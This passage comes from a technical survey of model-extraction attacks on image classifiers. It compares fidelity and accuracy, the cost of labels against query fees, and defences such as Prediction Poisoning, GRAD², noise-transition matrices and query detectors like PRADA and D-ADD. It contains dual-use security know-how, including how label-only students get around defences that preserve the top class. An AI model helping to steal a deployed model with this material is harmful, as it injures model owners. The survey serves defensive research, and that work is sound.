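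An attacker can measure fidelity by holding back some of the victim's predictions from training and checking how often the student matches them. This takes extra queries and measures agreement only on the kind of images the attacker has. An attacker who knows the task can also estimate accuracy by labelling some test images by hand. With 400 labelled images and a student that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to recognise a useful student but too large to choose between two similar ones.

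Published scores can overstate what an attacker would achieve. If researchers use the owner's test set to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, they rely on information that a real attacker would lack. Jagielski and colleagues reduce this problem in some of their experiments by reporting the median accuracy of the last 20 saved versions of the student instead of the best.

### How far accuracy and fidelity can differ

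Suppose the victim and the student each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes fall on different images, they disagree on 20, so fidelity, the share of images on which they agree, is 80%. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 10 images, fidelity is 100%.

In general, at least one model is wrong on at most (1 − a) + (1 − v) of the images, which gives the lower bound. And the models must disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least |a − v| of the images. So

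a + v − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − v|

with 0 as the lower bound if a + v is less than 1.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a ResNet-34 student reached 96.67% test accuracy, compared with its victim's 93.61%. With these accuracies, the formula allows a fidelity between 90.28% and 96.94%. The actual fidelity, calculated from the counts of shared and separate errors, was 93.50%. The student disagreed with the victim partly because it correctly classified some examples that the victim got wrong.

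High fidelity doesn't prove copying either. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently would agree on at least 81% of images, because both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 of them. Real models tend to misclassify the same images, so they can agree more often than that even when neither was trained on the other's predictions.

### Which attacker needs which measure

The attacker's motive determines which of these numbers matters. cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a blog post about the work of Jagielski and colleagues, argues that researchers should settle the motive before they design an attack. The paper itself separates theft, where the attacker wants a model to use, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to prepare another attack on the victim:

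| Purpose | What the student needs |
|---|---|
| Stop paying for the victim's answers | high accuracy |
| Make inputs that fool the victim | high fidelity, so that adversarial examples transfer |
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | probabilities close to the victim's |
| Inspect what the victim's hidden layers have learned | functional equivalence |

Functional equivalence means that student and victim give the same output for every possible input. It implies 100% fidelity on any test set, but no test set can establish it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to both networks' weights. They also construct networks with 3k hidden units that output zero everywhere except in a tiny region, which the attacker has to find. Copying such a network exactly takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number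 of values that an input feature can have. For 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴ queries.

Ordinary networks are easier to copy. The direct method from the same paper, which solves for the weights of a network with one hidden layer, produced copies that agreed with their victims on all 10,000 MNIST test images (handwritten digits) when the victim had up to 50,000 parameters. At 100,000 parameters, the copy disagreed on two images. The attacks took about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. With training added to correct small errors in the recovered weights, the method copied networks with 400,000 parameters at 99.31% fidelity, and every adversarial example made with a copy also fooled the victim.

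A student that only learns from answers doesn't get this close. To find out why, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the exact training images and settings of a classifier of clothing, which was about 90% accurate. They trained each kind of student ten times, varying the random starting weights and the random order of the images:

| Inputs | Fidelity, different randomness | Fidelity, same starting weights and order |
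|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even with the same starting weights and order, small differences in how the graphics processor carried out the calculations produced a different model. The paper concludes that training alone cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats this as the maximum that such an attacker reached. However, the figure applies only to this task. In another experiment in the same paper, students of a house-number classifier reached 97.61%. The difference between the rows does generalise. Two models can agree on more than nine in ten test images but on fewer than seven in ten unusual inputs.

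### From high accuracy to theft

An attack paper that reports a relative accuracy of 0.95x usually invites the conclusion that the attacker has stolen the model. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The student scores almost as high as the victim on the owner's test set.
2. The test set covers whatever makes the victim valuable.
3. The student would have scored much lower without the victim's answers.
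4. The attacker could not have bought the same improvement elsewhere for a similar price.

Test accuracy supports only the first of these, and the others can fail even when the score is excellent.

**Students that need no victim.** Jagielski and colleagues provide one of the few direct tests of what the victim adds. Their victim, trained on a billion Instagram images, put the correct class among its five most probable on 97.2% of ImageNet test images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. They trained the same students twice, once on the victim's answers and once on ImageNet's own human labels, without sending a single query:

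| Student | ImageNet images | Top-5 accuracy, human labels | Top-5 accuracy, victim's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-50 | all | 92.45% | 93.00% |
| ResNet-200 | all | 93.70% | 94.26% |

The best student in the table has a relative accuracy of 0.97x, which sounds like an almost complete theft. But the same network had 0.96x without any access to the victim. A more informative number is the share of the gap that the queries closed. If b is the accuracy of the student without queries, this share is

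(a − b) / (v − b) = (94.26 − 93.70) / (97.2 − 93.70) = 0.16

So with 1.3 million queries, the attacker closed about a sixth of the accuracy gap between an ordinary ImageNet classifier and the victim. Fidelity should also be compared with that of an ordinary classifier. The ResNet-200 trained on human labels for all the images already had a top-5 fidelity of 95.11%, and using the victim's answers raised it to 96.24%.

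The comparison is very different for an attacker who has no labels. ImageNet's labels are public, but Jagielski and colleagues treat the images as unlabelled to represent tasks for which no labels exist. A student trained without querying the victim would then have nothing to learn from, and the victim's answers would replace 1.3 million human labels and produce a slightly more accurate student. The fair baseline depends on what the attacker could have obtained without the victim.

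**Attackers who already hold the data.** Premise 3 is also doubtful when the attacker has the victim's own training images and lacks only their labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this case with MixMatch, a method in which the student also trains on labels that it guesses for the remaining images. All the attackers in this table had the complete training sets without labels, but only those using MixMatch made use of the images they hadn't sent to the victim:

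| Victim | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 97.36% | victim's answers only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN, 97.36% | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | victim's answers only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

A student trained with MixMatch on 250 queries reached higher test accuracy than one trained without it on 4,000. This is an impressive gain in query efficiency, but the images show things people easily recognize, such as house numbers, trucks and frogs, so one person could label 250 of them by hand. An attacker who can do that would have little need for the victim, however close the student's accuracy comes to the victim's.

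A high score means less on an easy task, where almost any method achieves it. Oliynyk and colleagues report that attacks generally do better against classifiers of handwritten digits than against classifiers for harder datasets. Of the 47 papers, 45 tested their attacks on CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits or the similar set of clothing pictures, while only eight used CIFAR-100.

Relative accuracy also does not correct for guessing. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, guessing would give 0.34x on the five stages of eye disease but less than 0.01x on the 200 bird species. The students scored 0.82x on eye disease and 0.89x on birds. Using the accuracy of guessing as b in the formula above changes these scores to 0.73 and 0.89.

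Premise 2 fails if the victim's value lies in inputs that are rare in the test set. Suppose a classifier of skin photographs recognises a dangerous condition that appears in 10 of 10,000 test images. A student that misses all ten loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but a hospital might have bought the service to catch those ten. In the clothing experiment, Jagielski and colleagues found that fidelity was easiest to achieve on the most typical images of each class, which suggests that students are weakest on rare inputs.

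Test accuracy can also understate a theft's success, because an attacker may want only a few of the victim's classes. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study by Okada and colleagues in which students that copied only some of the classes scored higher on their task than students that copied all of them with the same number of queries. Such a theft would fail a test on all the classes, although the attacker got everything they wanted.

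### The victim as a source of labels

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case against premises 3 and 4. It argues that most successful attacks depend on images from the victim's own distribution, and that an attacker who has such images gets little from the victim beyond labels. The attacker could replace such a "labeling oracle" with hired workers. The paper concludes that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat, because attacker and owner face similar costs.

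Their experiments start with an attacker who holds a random part of the victim's training data, sends only that to the victim and trains on the posteriors. They attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a language model of the BERT family, trained on a dataset called MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

| Share of training data held | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| (Victim's accuracy) | 95.54% | 83.64% |
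| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |

Next they let the attacker fill the rest of the query budget with unrelated data, such as pictures of house numbers for CIFAR-10 or sentences from Wikipedia for MNLI. An attacker who held 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data improved by up to 50%, while one who held half of it gained at most 1.4%. Unrelated queries can therefore partly substitute for training data when the attacker has little of it.

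To see where the benefit of unrelated queries comes from, Shafran and colleagues made the victim return a consistent but false answer whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Students that relied on unrelated queries then did much worse, in some cases no better than if the attacker had sent none. The effect was weaker for some text queries, which resembled the victim's own data too closely.

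This supports the idea that unrelated images work only because the victim processes them much as it processes images from its task. It doesn't show that the attack fails against ordinary victims, which return unaltered predictions for every query. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot reduce both the data and the queries it needs, but this applies only if the answers to unrelated queries reveal little about the task. The students in *Knockoff Nets* did well with unrelated photographs because the victims' answers to them were informative about the task.

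The central experiment compared students trained on the same images with three different sets of labels: the victim's posteriors, its hard labels and the true labels. The students were almost equally accurate, whatever share of the training data the attacker held. They also learned at the same speed, so using the victim's answers didn't save training time.

This seems to contradict the many papers in which posteriors produced better students than hard labels. The choice of images probably explains the difference, because a victim's posteriors for its own training images are usually close to the true labels. Shafran and colleagues found that posteriors helped somewhat when the attacker had little of the right data and the queries came from a very different source. The ImageNet experiment also points to an exception, because that victim's answers were slightly better than human labels.

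### What a label costs

Whether a supply of labels counts as a serious loss depends on what labels cost. Shafran and colleagues write the condition for a worthwhile attack as

n (p + c) > n′ (p′ + c′)

where n is the number of images the owner labelled, p the price per label and c the cost of collecting one image. The same letters with a prime are the attacker's number of queries, price per query and collection cost. For CIFAR-10 they estimate that labelling all 60,000 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon, and that collecting the images is practically free.

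A data-free attack with 20 million queries is then worthwhile only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20 million, or $0.00012. That is about half the $0.00025 per query ($0.25 per 1,000) used in the cost estimates for data-free attacks. An attacker who has 3,000 of the training images and sends only those would break even at $0.80 per query.

The two attackers don't end up with the same model, however. Truong and colleagues' data-free student reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues treat the 3,000 images, 5% of the data, as sufficient to copy the model, but their student trained on twice as many reached only 79.21%. A fair comparison would measure what each method costs to reach the same accuracy.

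CIFAR-10 also favours Shafran and colleagues' argument because its labels are so cheap. Mazeika and colleagues point out that collecting and labelling data by hand can cost the company behind a prediction service millions of dollars. Suppose a specialist charges $2 to grade one photograph of a retina. Labelling 34,000 photographs, the size of the eye-disease training set in *Knockoff Nets*, would cost $68,000. The same number of queries would cost $8.50 at $0.25 per 1,000. An attacker who already has ungraded photographs needs only the labels, which are most of what the victim's owner paid for. Shafran and colleagues partly concede this, naming medical data as a case where the victim may be the cheapest source.

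The labelling-oracle argument is strongest for everyday objects, the focus of most research, and weakest for expert judgments. Even for expert judgments, the attacker must have suitable images, and medical photographs are often harder to obtain than pictures of birds. Attackers with neither images nor labels are the least likely to make an accurate copy, although they have the most to gain from the victim model.

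### Why published attacks are hard to compare

Even when a theft is real, its score is hard to compare with one from another paper, because attackers rarely start with the same data, outputs and knowledge of the victim's architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish 24 combinations of these conditions. The most common one, with unrelated images, hard labels and a different architecture, contains at most 11 of the 47 papers.

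Papers within the same combination may still report different things. None of the three measures appears in all 47 papers. Accuracy is the most common, but it means little unless the paper also gives the victim's accuracy. Fidelity is often missing. Six papers omit some details of the victim's architecture, and four omit some of the student's.

The review recommends that researchers state in advance what the attacker knows, report both accuracy and fidelity, and leave the standard test set unchanged. It also recommends removing the parts of an attack one at a time to see which ones help, for instance by comparing a group of students with a single student. Its other recommendations are to publish code and failed experiments, and to test attacks on harder datasets, on real services and against defences.

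Oliynyk and colleagues' advice on baselines is less complete. They recommend comparing a new attack with earlier attacks under the same conditions. This shows which attack is better, but most of the accuracy of every attack could still come from good images and pretrained weights. Checking for this requires a baseline student that never queries the victim.

### What a sound report of an attack contains

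The no-query baseline should be a student with the same images, architecture, starting weights and training methods as the attacker's, but without the victim's answers. It can use public labels, or as many hand labels as the attacker could buy for the price of the queries. The training methods should match because a better method can raise accuracy without the victim. In the ImageNet experiments with 10% of the images, ordinary training on human labels gave a top-1 accuracy of 61.2%. Having the student also learn to recognise rotated images, which requires no labels, raised this to 62.5%, and then replacing the human labels with the victim's answers raised it to 64.5%. The rotation task therefore accounted for 1.3 of the 3.3 points gained.

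Researchers should report accuracy at several query budgets, because a single figure doesn't show whether the student has stopped improving or how few queries would have been enough. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, a limit set by money or by the service, from the number of queries an attack needs, and note that papers often confuse the two. They also want researchers to count the queries used to monitor training. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), a study of attacks that receive only hard labels, explicitly counts repeated queries of the same input towards its budget of 102,400 but excludes the researchers' own queries to evaluate the finished student. An attack that sends each input five times can therefore label only 20,480 different inputs.

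A paper should report fidelity alongside accuracy on the same test images, including for the baseline student. If the supposed purpose is reconnaissance, the paper should also report results on the inputs that such an attacker would use, and describe exactly how the researchers made any adversarial examples.

The cost of an attack includes more than query fees. The attacker must also collect images, train the student and pay for the trial runs that find good settings. Oliynyk and colleagues know of no established way to estimate the cost of creating a model from scratch, so the cost to compare against is uncertain too. Dividing the number of queries by the number of images in the victim's training set gives a rough substitute for this comparison that at least accounts for the size of the task.

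Repeated runs show how much of the difference in accuracy between two attacks is due to chance. The random starting weights, the order of the images and the random choice of queries all affect the student's accuracy. The test set adds more uncertainty. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so a new attack that beats an old one by half a point in a single run may not be better.

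Research on language models has begun to adopt some of these practices. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) gives six attacks the same query budget, trains a new student for every configuration, varies the budget for four of the attacks, and reports capability, fidelity and output quality separately. Even the most careful image-classifier studies omit some of these practices. Shafran and colleagues compare their students with ones trained on true labels and discuss costs in detail, but they measure only accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues report a baseline and fidelity for ImageNet, but they give a single result for each setting and do not estimate the attack's cost.

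## Defences: altered posteriors, query detection and proof of copying

The owner of a classifier can act against theft by altering its predictions so that they make poor training labels, by looking for suspicious accounts and withholding useful predictions from them, or by proving where a copy came from once it turns up. The victim models in this section are image classifiers unless otherwise stated.

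### The limits on an altered answer

An owner who alters answers usually doesn't know which customers are attackers, so honest customers receive altered answers too. Suppose the victim computes the posterior p and the interface returns p̃ instead. The owner wants p̃ to make the student as inaccurate as possible, under these conditions:

- the entries of p̃ are not negative and sum to 1;
- the L1 distance Σₖ |p̃ₖ − pₖ| is at most a chosen limit, ε;
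- if the owner insists on it, the most probable class stays the same.

The L1 distance counts any probability moved between classes twice, once for the class that loses it and once for the class that gains it. For example, changing (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) moves 0.2 from the first class to the second, which gives an L1 distance of 0.4. A limit of ε therefore lets the owner move up to ε/2 of the probability, and the largest possible distance is 2.

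The student's final accuracy depends on the attacker's whole training run, which the owner can't see. The defences below therefore try to spoil a single training step and rely on the damage adding up over the run.

### Prediction Poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, try to turn the student's training step away from its true direction. With the cross-entropy loss, a step moves the student's weights w along

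u = −∇H(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ gₖ, where gₖ = ∇ ln qₖ

and the gradients are with respect to w. Each gₖ is the direction that raises the student's log-probability for class k. The posterior only sets the proportions in which the K directions are mixed, so an owner who returns p̃ changes the mixture to a = Σₖ p̃ₖ gₖ. The defence looks for the p̃ that maximises

‖ a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖ ‖² = 2 (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the altered step and the true one. The two sides are equal because both vectors on the left have length 1. The value is 0 if the steps point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite.

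In the earlier training example, the victim's posterior was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for wren, finch and robin, and the student's was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If we treat the student's three logits as its only weights, the true step is p − q = (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). If the interface returns (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the step becomes (0, 0.1, −0.1). The inner product of the two steps is 0 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0, so they are at right angles. The altered step no longer raises the student's probability for wren, and instead moves some probability from robin to finch.

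The owner would need the student's weights to calculate gₖ exactly. Orekondy and colleagues used a surrogate network instead, and got the best results from one with random weights that they never trained. They suspect that a network with a high loss gives more useful gradients.

The objective is also hard to maximise, because it rises in every direction from p and a gradient search tends to stop at a poor answer. The defence instead uses a shortcut, which computes the angle that complete certainty in each class would produce, picks the class with the largest angle and moves p towards certainty in that class until the change reaches the limit. In the example, certainty in finch gives the largest angle, 134°. With a limit of 0.4, the shortcut returns (0.525, 0.4, 0.075), which turns the step by 79°. The answer (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is just as close to p and turns the step by 90°, so the shortcut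 can miss the best answer.

Orekondy and colleagues measured the angles for a CIFAR-10 student, this time giving the defence the student's actual weights. With the distance limited to 1.0, the average angle was 24.9°, which slows the student's learning but doesn't reverse it. The average exceeded 90° only at the maximum distance of 2, where it was 114.7° and the student's loss on test images rose during training.

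### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues make the problem easier by choosing a target direction t in the space of the student's weights and pushing the step as far along it as possible. The distance a step covers along t is proportional to the inner product

a·t = Σₖ p̃ₖ (gₖ·t) = Σₖ p̃ₖ cₖ

Each cₖ = gₖ·t is a single number, the gain from putting probability on class k. The objective is linear in p̃ because it no longer divides by the length of the vector a.

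Suppose the gains for wren, finch and robin are 1, 3 and 2, and the posterior is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The unaltered answer gives

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.5

With an L1 limit of 0.4, the owner can move 0.2 of probability. The best move is from the class with the lowest gain to the one with the highest, which is from wren to finch. The result is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the objective rises to

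0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.9

No other answer within the limit does better, because moving one unit of probability raises the objective by at most 3 − 1 = 2, and the owner can move only 0.2 units.

The top class is still wren, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. With a limit of 0.6, the best answer would be (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and an honest customer would see "finch" as the top class.

If the class with the lowest gain has too little probability, the owner takes the rest from the class with the next-lowest gain. With gains of 2, 3 and 1 and a limit of 0.4, robin has only 0.1 to take, so the owner takes the other 0.1 from wren and the answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Mazeika and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds the best answer. Its slowest step is sorting the classes by gain.

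The gains also take little computation. Prediction Poisoning needs every gₖ, and each one takes a separate backward pass through the surrogate, so 200 bird species require 200 passes. Gradient redirection needs only the numbers cₖ, which are the derivatives of a·t with respect to the entries of p̃, so the owner can compute them all at once by differentiating through the backward pass. This adds about as much computation as three forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

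The full defence, GRAD², adds a better surrogate and a fixed target. The surrogate trains for ten epochs on the victim's answers to the attacker's own queries. The target is a vector of ones, which pushes all the student's weights upwards. This direction is not especially harmful in itself, but it is the same for every query, so the alterations reinforce each other. If each image had its own target, the changes for different images could cancel out.

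The surrogate gives the defence an unrealistic advantage because, in the experiments, the owner has all the attacker's queries before returning any answers. A real owner would receive them one at a time, mixed with other users' queries.

### What a given amount of distortion achieves

Mazeika and colleagues compared the defences at the same average L1 distance, for attackers with related images (distribution-aware) and unrelated ones (knowledge-limited). They report the students' error rates, which this table converts to accuracy:

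| Victim's task | Attacker's images | No defence | Gradient redirection, L1 0.1 | Gradient redirection, L1 0.2 | Gradient redirection, L1 0.5 | Prediction Poisoning, L1 0.5 | Random, L1 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | related | 91.0% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | unrelated | 89.8% | 89.4% | 88.3% | 83.0% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | related | 64.5% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 55.9% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
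| CIFAR-100 | unrelated | 55.5% | 53.7% | 52.0% | 43.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| 200 birds | related | 59.7% | 58.2% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| 200 birds | unrelated | 58.7% | 57.5% | 53.9% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The last column is a simple baseline that moves probability to a randomly chosen wrong class.

At an L1 distance of 0.1, gradient redirection lowers the student's accuracy by less than 2 points. At 0.5 it lowers accuracy by between 6.5 and 17 points, and by slightly more when the images are unrelated. The choice of direction matters more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10 the random baseline has almost no effect, so nearly all of the protection comes from the direction. On birds with unrelated images, random changes protect as well as Prediction Poisoning and almost as well as gradient redirection.

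Prediction Poisoning did better in its inventors' experiments, which measured the harm to the owner by lost accuracy. Against a Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries, it lowered the student's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 69.8% and the owner's by less than one point. On birds, it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the owner's by 2 points. When Mazeika and colleagues allowed the same 2-point loss on birds, the student lost 12 points with related images and 16 with unrelated ones, compared with 23 in the original experiments. The two teams used different networks, so the results need not conflict.

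### The noise-transition defence

In 2024, Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, did away with the calculation for each query. Their owner works out one K × K matrix T in advance and multiplies every posterior by it:

p̃ⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ

Row i determines how the probability of class i spreads over all the classes. Every row sums to 1, and the owner aims for a matrix whose diagonal entry is the largest in each row. For the three birds, the matrix might be:

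| Victim's class | Share to wren | Share to finch | Share to robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Finch | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Robin | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If the victim gives "wren" a probability of 1 for a photograph, the interface returns the first row, (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). The top class is still right, but a student that trains on many such answers learns about as much as it would from a dataset full of labelling errors, in which wren photographs are labelled "wren" 45% of the time, "finch" 40% and "robin" 15%.

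When a posterior is less certain, the matrix can change which class ranks first. It turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.37, 0.395, 0.235), which makes finch the top class. The defence therefore reduces the accuracy of the owner's model somewhat, even though the diagonal entries are the largest.

To find a good matrix, the owner simulates a theft with a surrogate student:

1. The surrogate takes a trial training step on posteriors altered by the current matrix.
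2. The owner adjusts the matrix so that this step would leave the surrogate less confident in the victim's top classes, while the altered posteriors still favour those classes.
3. The owner replaces negative entries with zero and rescales each row to sum to 1.
4. The surrogate takes a real training step with the new matrix, and the process repeats.

The simulation makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues compared the optimised matrix with one that spreads the same amount of noise evenly over the wrong classes, using a CIFAR-10 attack with unrelated images. The student's accuracy was 32.4% with the optimised matrix and 71.4% with the even one, while the owner's accuracy was nearly the same (93.9% and 94.8%).

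Wu and colleagues then compared several defences, each allowed to cost the owner one point of accuracy. These are the students' accuracies:

| Victim's task | Attacker's images | No defence | Random | Prediction Poisoning | Gradient redirection | Noise transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | related | 91.8% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | unrelated | 85.2% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 77.4% | 61.8% |
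| CIFAR-100 | related | 66.8% | 63.2% | 58.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | unrelated | 52.0% | 43.2% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 28.0% |
| 200 birds | related | 62.1% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| 200 birds | unrelated | 48.9% | 33.5% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 19.1% |

The noise-transition defence has the best result in every row, but its advantage shrinks when the attacker has related images. On CIFAR-10, such an attacker still trains a student that reaches 0.88 times the victim's accuracy.

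On birds, the random baseline beats both gradient-based defences here. Mazeika and colleagues found the opposite: for the same degradation of the victim's predictions, random changes left the student about 4 to 6 points more accurate than gradient redirection did. Each team found its own method best overall, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either team's table.

The two tables also measure different kinds of damage to the victim's predictions. For one CIFAR-10 matrix, Wu and colleagues report a noise rate of 77%, which lowers the owner's accuracy by 2.35% and the student's by 14%. If the noise rate is the average share of probability that leaves the victim's class, a completely confident posterior loses 0.77 from that class on average, which puts it at an L1 distance of 1.54 from the original. Mazeika and colleagues' tables omit any result with a distance above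 1.0, because they consider that much distortion unacceptable. The noise-transition defence therefore preserves the label well for honest customers, but probably distorts the probabilities they receive.

Owners can also train the victim so that students learn poorly from its predictions. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) classes this approach separately from defences that alter a finished model's answers. The best-known example, the "nasty teacher", is trained to classify correctly while making its posteriors differ as much as possible from those of a normal network. It reduced the victim's accuracy by one point, and the student reached 76.7% on CIFAR-10 with unrelated images and 87.3% with related ones. These results are close to those of gradient redirection. Wu and colleagues also cite two studies that successfully distilled models of this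 kind.

### Students that keep only the top class

A defence that always preserves the top class can't affect a student trained on hard labels. The largest entry of p̃ is in the same position as the largest entry of p, so an attacker who discards the probabilities gets the same labels an undefended victim would return. Against this attacker, the defence protects the owner no more than returning only labels would.

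The protection gained by returning only labels depends on the task. Orekondy and colleagues found that replacing posteriors with labels lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets student by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 23.4 points on birds. They also tested two defences that preserve the top class, a restricted version of Prediction Poisoning and the older reverse sigmoid, by training CIFAR-10 students on that class alone. Both defences had clearly hurt students that used the full posterior, but the label-only students recovered up to 1.0 times the original performance.

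Without the restriction, Prediction Poisoning still lowered a label-only student's score by 9 points. The defence can do this without ruining the service because its effect depends on how certain the victim is. Moving ε/2 from the top class to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by ε, so the top class can change only if the gap was no larger than ε. On ordinary photographs of its own classes, a good classifier often has a gap close to 1, so its top class stays the same for any ε below that. On unrelated photographs the gap is often smaller, so more of the labels change. If this explanation is right, the defence works mainly against attackers who use unrelated images, even though it doesn't try to detect them.

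Mazeika and colleagues also tested label-only students against GRAD², which doesn't preserve the top class either. These students were less accurate than those trained on posteriors when the owner altered the posteriors slightly, but they lost less accuracy as the alterations grew. Mazeika and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because the label-only students did worse in most settings. The result also means that more distortion eventually harms honest customers more than it harms an attacker who uses only labels.

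If the interface returns only labels, the owner can alter its output only by returning some wrong ones. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), which studies networks that classify graph data, tests a defence that changes each prediction with a probability of 10%. The paper's attack still outperformed the other attacks it was compared with. The defence also substantially reduces accuracy, since a classifier that is right 90% of the time would then be right only about 81% of the time.

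### What honest customers lose

Accuracy is a poor measure of the harm to customers who use the probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Customers rely on calibration when they decide which answers to trust or weigh the risks of different mistakes.

An eye clinic might refer patients to a specialist if their predicted probability of disease exceeds 0.2. For one patient, the victim computes 0.92 for "healthy" and 0.08 for "diseased". An L1 limit of 0.4 allows the interface to return 0.72 and 0.28. The top class is unchanged, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy, but the clinic now refers a patient who doesn't need it. For another patient, the same limit could turn a probability of disease of 0.3 into 0.1, and the clinic would miss someone it should have referred.

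Under a limit of ε, any single probability can change by up to ε/2. The clinic can be sure it is on the right side of its threshold only if the returned probability is more than ε/2 from that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a limit of 0.4, the clinic can't rely on any reassuring answer above zero.

Altering the probabilities also makes confident answers less useful. With a limit of 0.95, the interface can return 0.525 for wren and 0.475 for finch when the victim was certain of wren. A customer who sends every answer with a confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer would have to send this one. Reverse sigmoid flattens the probabilities even more. On handwritten digits, at an average L1 distance of 1.0, its answers had an average entropy of 3.02 bits. The maximum for ten classes, reached when all are equally probable, is 3.32 bits, so the answers contained little information beyond the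 label.

Altering the probabilities makes them less useful to customers who need accurate ones. The owner can't solve this by telling honest customers how to undo the changes, because an attacker with an ordinary account could do the same and use the corrected probabilities as training labels.

Mazeika and colleagues developed their defence partly so that companies could publish more of the posterior, since withholding it hurts customers and hinders outside scrutiny. Their results offer little prospect of this. At an average L1 distance of 0.1, the probabilities would still be useful for many purposes, but the student loses almost no accuracy. At 0.5, the student loses a meaningful amount of accuracy, but a single probability can typically be off by 0.25.

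*Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper about language models, likewise concludes that stronger alterations harm honest users and are hard to deploy where answer quality matters. It also mentions a defence by Dziedzic and colleagues that leaves the answers intact but requires the customer's side to do some computation for each query, so a large attack takes more computation. Honest customers get exact probabilities, but their queries also take more computing time.

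### Detecting unusual queries

An owner who could recognise attackers could give them useless answers and still give honest customers exact ones. *PRADA* (2018) looks for attackers in the pattern of each account's queries. According to *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), PRADA measures the distances between an account's images and raises an alarm if these distances fit a normal distribution too poorly.

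PRADA works well against attackers who start with a few real images and repeatedly make slightly altered versions of them, because this mixture produces an unusual pattern of distances. It works much less well against attackers who send ordinary photographs. Mei and colleagues, who developed a competing detector, set PRADA's threshold so that it accepted 95% of honest queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. At that threshold it also accepted 95.5% of an attacker's CIFAR-100 images, so it was no better than guessing. It did better when the attacker sent pictures of indoor scenes to a flower classifier, accepting 17.7% of them.

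Adaptive misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, rates how unlike the training data each image is and mixes false predictions into the answers for the unusual ones. How well it works depends on the attacker's images. In the comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, at an L1 distance of 0.5, it lowered the CIFAR-100 student's accuracy to 38.8% when the images were unrelated to the training data, compared with 43.2% for gradient redirection. When the images were related, it did worse than gradient redirection, with a student accuracy of 58.2% compared with 55.9%.

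A single image is weak evidence, because honest customers sometimes send odd pictures and attackers sometimes send normal ones. D-ADD therefore judges a short run of queries from the same account. It works with the features that the victim's last layer receives:

1. Before opening the service, the owner records the mean and covariance of the features of each class's training images.
2. For each account, the detector keeps the features and predicted classes of the last 16 or 32 queries.
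3. It groups these queries by predicted class and compares the mean and covariance of each group with those of the training images.
4. It averages the differences, giving more weight to classes with more queries.
5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the interface returns a random answer. Otherwise it returns the true one.

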